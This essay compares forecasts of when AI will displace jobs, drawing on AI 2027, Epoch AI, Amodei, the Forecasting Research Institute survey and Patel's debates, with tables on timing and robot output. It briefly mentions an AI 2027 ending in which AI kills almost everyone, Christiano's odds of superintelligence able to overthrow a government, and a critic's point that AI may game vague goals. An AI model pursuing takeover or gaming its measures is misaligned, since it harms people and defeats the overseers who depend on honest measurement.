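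Change is fast in those two years of the story because AI removes the obstacles that Narayanan expects to last for decades. It advises politicians better than any person could. Governments waive regulations in special economic zones, where AI directs human builders through their phones and smart glasses. The US drug regulator is still slow to approve new medicines. The faster changes require AI far more capable than a good office worker, so the story offers little insight into what would happen if progress stalled at that level.

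According to a note in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, its writers chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AGI, though their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. In the story, widespread job losses come less than a year after AI becomes a superhuman researcher. Lifland and colleagues now think AI is likely to reach that milestone in 2027. If it did so late in the year and the same delay followed, large-scale job losses would begin in 2028. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, a possibility that worries the writers much more than job loss.

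### An explosion with little effect outside the laboratory

Axios pointed out in August 2026 that even if an intelligence explosion happened rapidly inside the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to change. If a laboratory automated its research at the end of 2027, then under Narayanan's stages the first products might appear in 2028, people might spend years after that learning to use them, and most reorganisation might not finish until the mid-2040s.

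That timetable is harder to believe for unregulated office work, because an employer could buy expert-level AI immediately and a competitor might do so first. Slow adoption could also make the change more abrupt within each firm. An employer who waited until 2035 would skip eight years of weaker systems and might cut many jobs at once. National employment would change gradually only if employers switched in different years.

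### Job losses before any research explosion

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. This reverses the usual story, which the forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

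They argue that AI developers should earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and a company that pays for research keeps only part of the benefit.

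Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, and judged that only six needed only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. AI that could do the whole job would need to use equipment, work with colleagues and manage long projects, and with those abilities it could do most other jobs too. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of automation, spread over years or even decades.

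The argument about skills works better for medicine than for AI research, which already happens on computers and often gives quick results. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, while American payrolls showed no wave of job losses. Partial automation of AI research has therefore come before widespread displacement elsewhere. But Erdil and Barnett's prediction concerns *full* automation of research, which has not happened, so they could still be right that displacement elsewhere will come first.

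In the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the forum version of Erdil and Barnett's essay, one of the two wrote that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything. So they agree with *AI 2027* about what AI will eventually be able to do, but they expect the public to see mass job displacement well before AI transforms science, while in *AI 2027* most of it comes afterwards.

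### Amodei's warning about entry-level office work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. AI could cause these losses without automating its own research if it became good enough at the routine writing, analysis and checking that firms give to beginners.

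The two parts of Amodei's warning, that half of entry-level jobs could disappear and that unemployment could reach 10%, are hard to reconcile. In the ADP payroll data, 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI held at most about 6% of jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and none of the workers who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise by about three points, from a little over 4% when Amodei spoke to about 7%. Reaching 10% would take a broader definition of entry-level work, heavy losses among experienced staff, or a recession.

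Jobs have disappeared much more slowly than this so far. Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, or roughly 3% a year. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year, more than four times as fast. A widespread hiring freeze could cause that without any layoffs, so the warning is not absurd. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, though AI is only one possible cause of the increase.

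In a scenario described by Euronews (2026), AI agents write all computer code and carry out weeks-long research projects by 2027. Office workers who lose their jobs move into lower-paid roles and manual trades, and the extra competition lowers wages there. The American economy enters a recession by mid-2027, which helps push unemployment past 10% by 2028. The scenario does not begin with a laboratory breakthrough, but it depends on employers acting quickly and on lost wages reducing spending faster than cheaper products increase it.

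### Gradual AI in a slow economy

Jones and Tonetti give the clearest numbers for the slowest combination. In their model, which is based on the history of automation, machines take over more and more of the work of producing goods and ideas. Growth speeds up for the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the speedup, and 19% higher by 2060. That is about 0.3 points of extra growth a year until 2040 and 0.7 points a year over the following two decades. The gains are this slow because of "weak links", tasks that people still do and that hold back everything else.

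This forecast is about output, and jobs could change much more. Machines might take over most tasks while output growth barely sped up, and many people would then have to find new work among the remaining tasks. But that work would still exist, and it would be valuable because the rest of production would depend on it.

Forecasters outside the AI companies also expect a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It asked about AI that companies can buy and that meets two conditions:

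1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Lifland and colleagues give similar AI a comparable chance of arriving before 2028, more than 20 years sooner.

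The panel has already underestimated AI in the short run. When the survey began, AI could do software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also thought eight hours would take until 2030, but AI would get there in early 2027 if the task length doubled every seven months, the slower of the two rates Anthropic has reported. This is a good reason to bring the panel's later dates forward, but it isn't enough to work out by how much, because software tasks are a small part of what the definition covers.

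The definition is also a poor guide to layoffs. AI could replace millions of average workers long before it outperformed the top tenth of workers in every occupation. It could also meet the definition but cost five times a worker's wage, in which case few employers would replace workers with it.

### Patel's change of mind

Some people now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did before. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

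METR's findings at Anthropic influenced Patel, as did AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that it solved the prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI companies care less about theory than mathematicians do, because they mainly want to know which changes make a model better. Patiently testing many small ideas should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

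A reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because what Patel described was nothing like Jim's own experience at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor, and that people who think it could automate all white-collar work are wrong. But he forecasts that AI with a narrow talent for research will make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting systems will be able to learn as generally as people do.

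The case for sudden job loss depends mostly on whether advances in AI research carry over to other work. Patel points out that researchers invented the Transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple programming, yet both proved useful almost everywhere. But total employment barely changed over the roughly six years of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6. For another advance of that size to cause sudden job loss, it would have to affect work very differently, perhaps by letting AI do all the tasks in jobs where it now does only some.

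Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI cannot game. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Using those measures might well produce an AI that learns faster, but it would still have to learn on the job what a particular employer counts as good work.

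*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion Patel hosted between Kokotajlo and Erdil on 27 November. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone, meaning roughly ten years of progress in six months, at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He expects faster research to also remove other weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more examples than a person needs. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify that much confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

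Even so, they did not think their probabilities were very far apart, and they agreed that society needs a plan in either case. Paul Christiano, who proposed the output test for a slow takeoff, also takes very early arrival seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

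### Forecasts of different events

These dates look like rival answers to one question, but the people giving them are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at office work | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
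| Narayanan | Firms have reorganised around AI | A couple of decades from 2026 |

None of the people in the table predicts an unemployment rate. Patel and Narayanan could both be right if AI reached expert level in 2030 and firms were still reorganising in 2045.

Even for one worker, AI being able to do some tasks doesn't necessarily mean losing the job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher estimated when AI could do some of their own tasks. One was moving a finished article onto two websites, which an AI agent had tried but had trouble with the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the whole task by mid-2028, but warned readers not to treat such dates as forecasts of losing the job.

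### Robots have to be built

A better model can reach millions of computers in a day, but nurse's assistants and roofers will keep working until machines can do the physical part of their jobs and manufacturers have built enough of them. Erdil expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but repairing a roof is much harder.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories could yield about 100,000 robots a month. In the ending where the race continues, production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. To see what these rates would mean, suppose that 50 million American jobs are mainly physical and that each robot replaces one worker.

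| Robots made per month at first | Time needed if output stays the same | Time needed if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 million | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |

Robots that worked day and night would shorten these times, while breakdowns and exports would lengthen them. Even the fastest case takes more than two years after production reaches a million robots a month. A sudden loss of all jobs is therefore much less plausible than a sudden loss of office jobs.

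Manual workers could gain or lose in the meantime. In *AI 2027*, very high salaries draw displaced office workers into building factories. In the scenario that Euronews describes, displaced office workers crowd into manual trades and wages fall. The outcomes differ because trillions of dollars go into construction in *AI 2027*, while the Euronews scenario has a recession.

### Which assumptions move the date

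A simple calculation shows how each disagreement affects jobs. Suppose a laboratory automates its research at the end of 2027 and needs another year to produce AI that can do whole office jobs. Employers then adopt it at an even pace over ten years, and a fifth of all jobs disappear. These numbers are invented, and each later row of the table changes one of them.

| Change | Losses begin | Losses end | Share of all jobs lost per year |
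|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2039 | 2% |
| The laboratory automates research eight years later | 2037 | 2047 | 2% |
| AI needs five years to get from research to office jobs | 2033 | 2043 | 2% |
| Weaker AI starts replacing people in 2027 | 2027 | 2039 | 1.7% |
| Employers take two years | 2029 | 2031 | 10% |
| Employers take twenty years | 2029 | 2049 | 1% |
| People keep an essential task in three quarters of these jobs | 2029 | 2039 | 0.5% |

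The software explosion that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about would mostly affect when job losses begin. How steep the losses are depends on what employers do, which Narayanan and his critics disagree about, and on how many jobs still include a task that only people can do. The decline could therefore be gradual or steep whether or not Patel's dates are right.

The assumptions partly depend on each other. AI produced by an intelligence explosion might help firms reorganise, which would make job losses both start earlier and rise faster. Assuming an even pace of losses is also optimistic. If a recession led employers to make three years of cuts in one year, 6% of all jobs would be lost that year in the first row's scenario.

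The speed of job losses also determines who is harmed. In the first row, the affected occupations lose a tenth of their original jobs each year. If 15% of their staff leave every year anyway, employers could at first make the cuts just by hiring fewer people, which would mainly harm people looking for their first job. If employers took two years, the same occupations would lose half their jobs in the first year, and most of those harmed would be existing workers.
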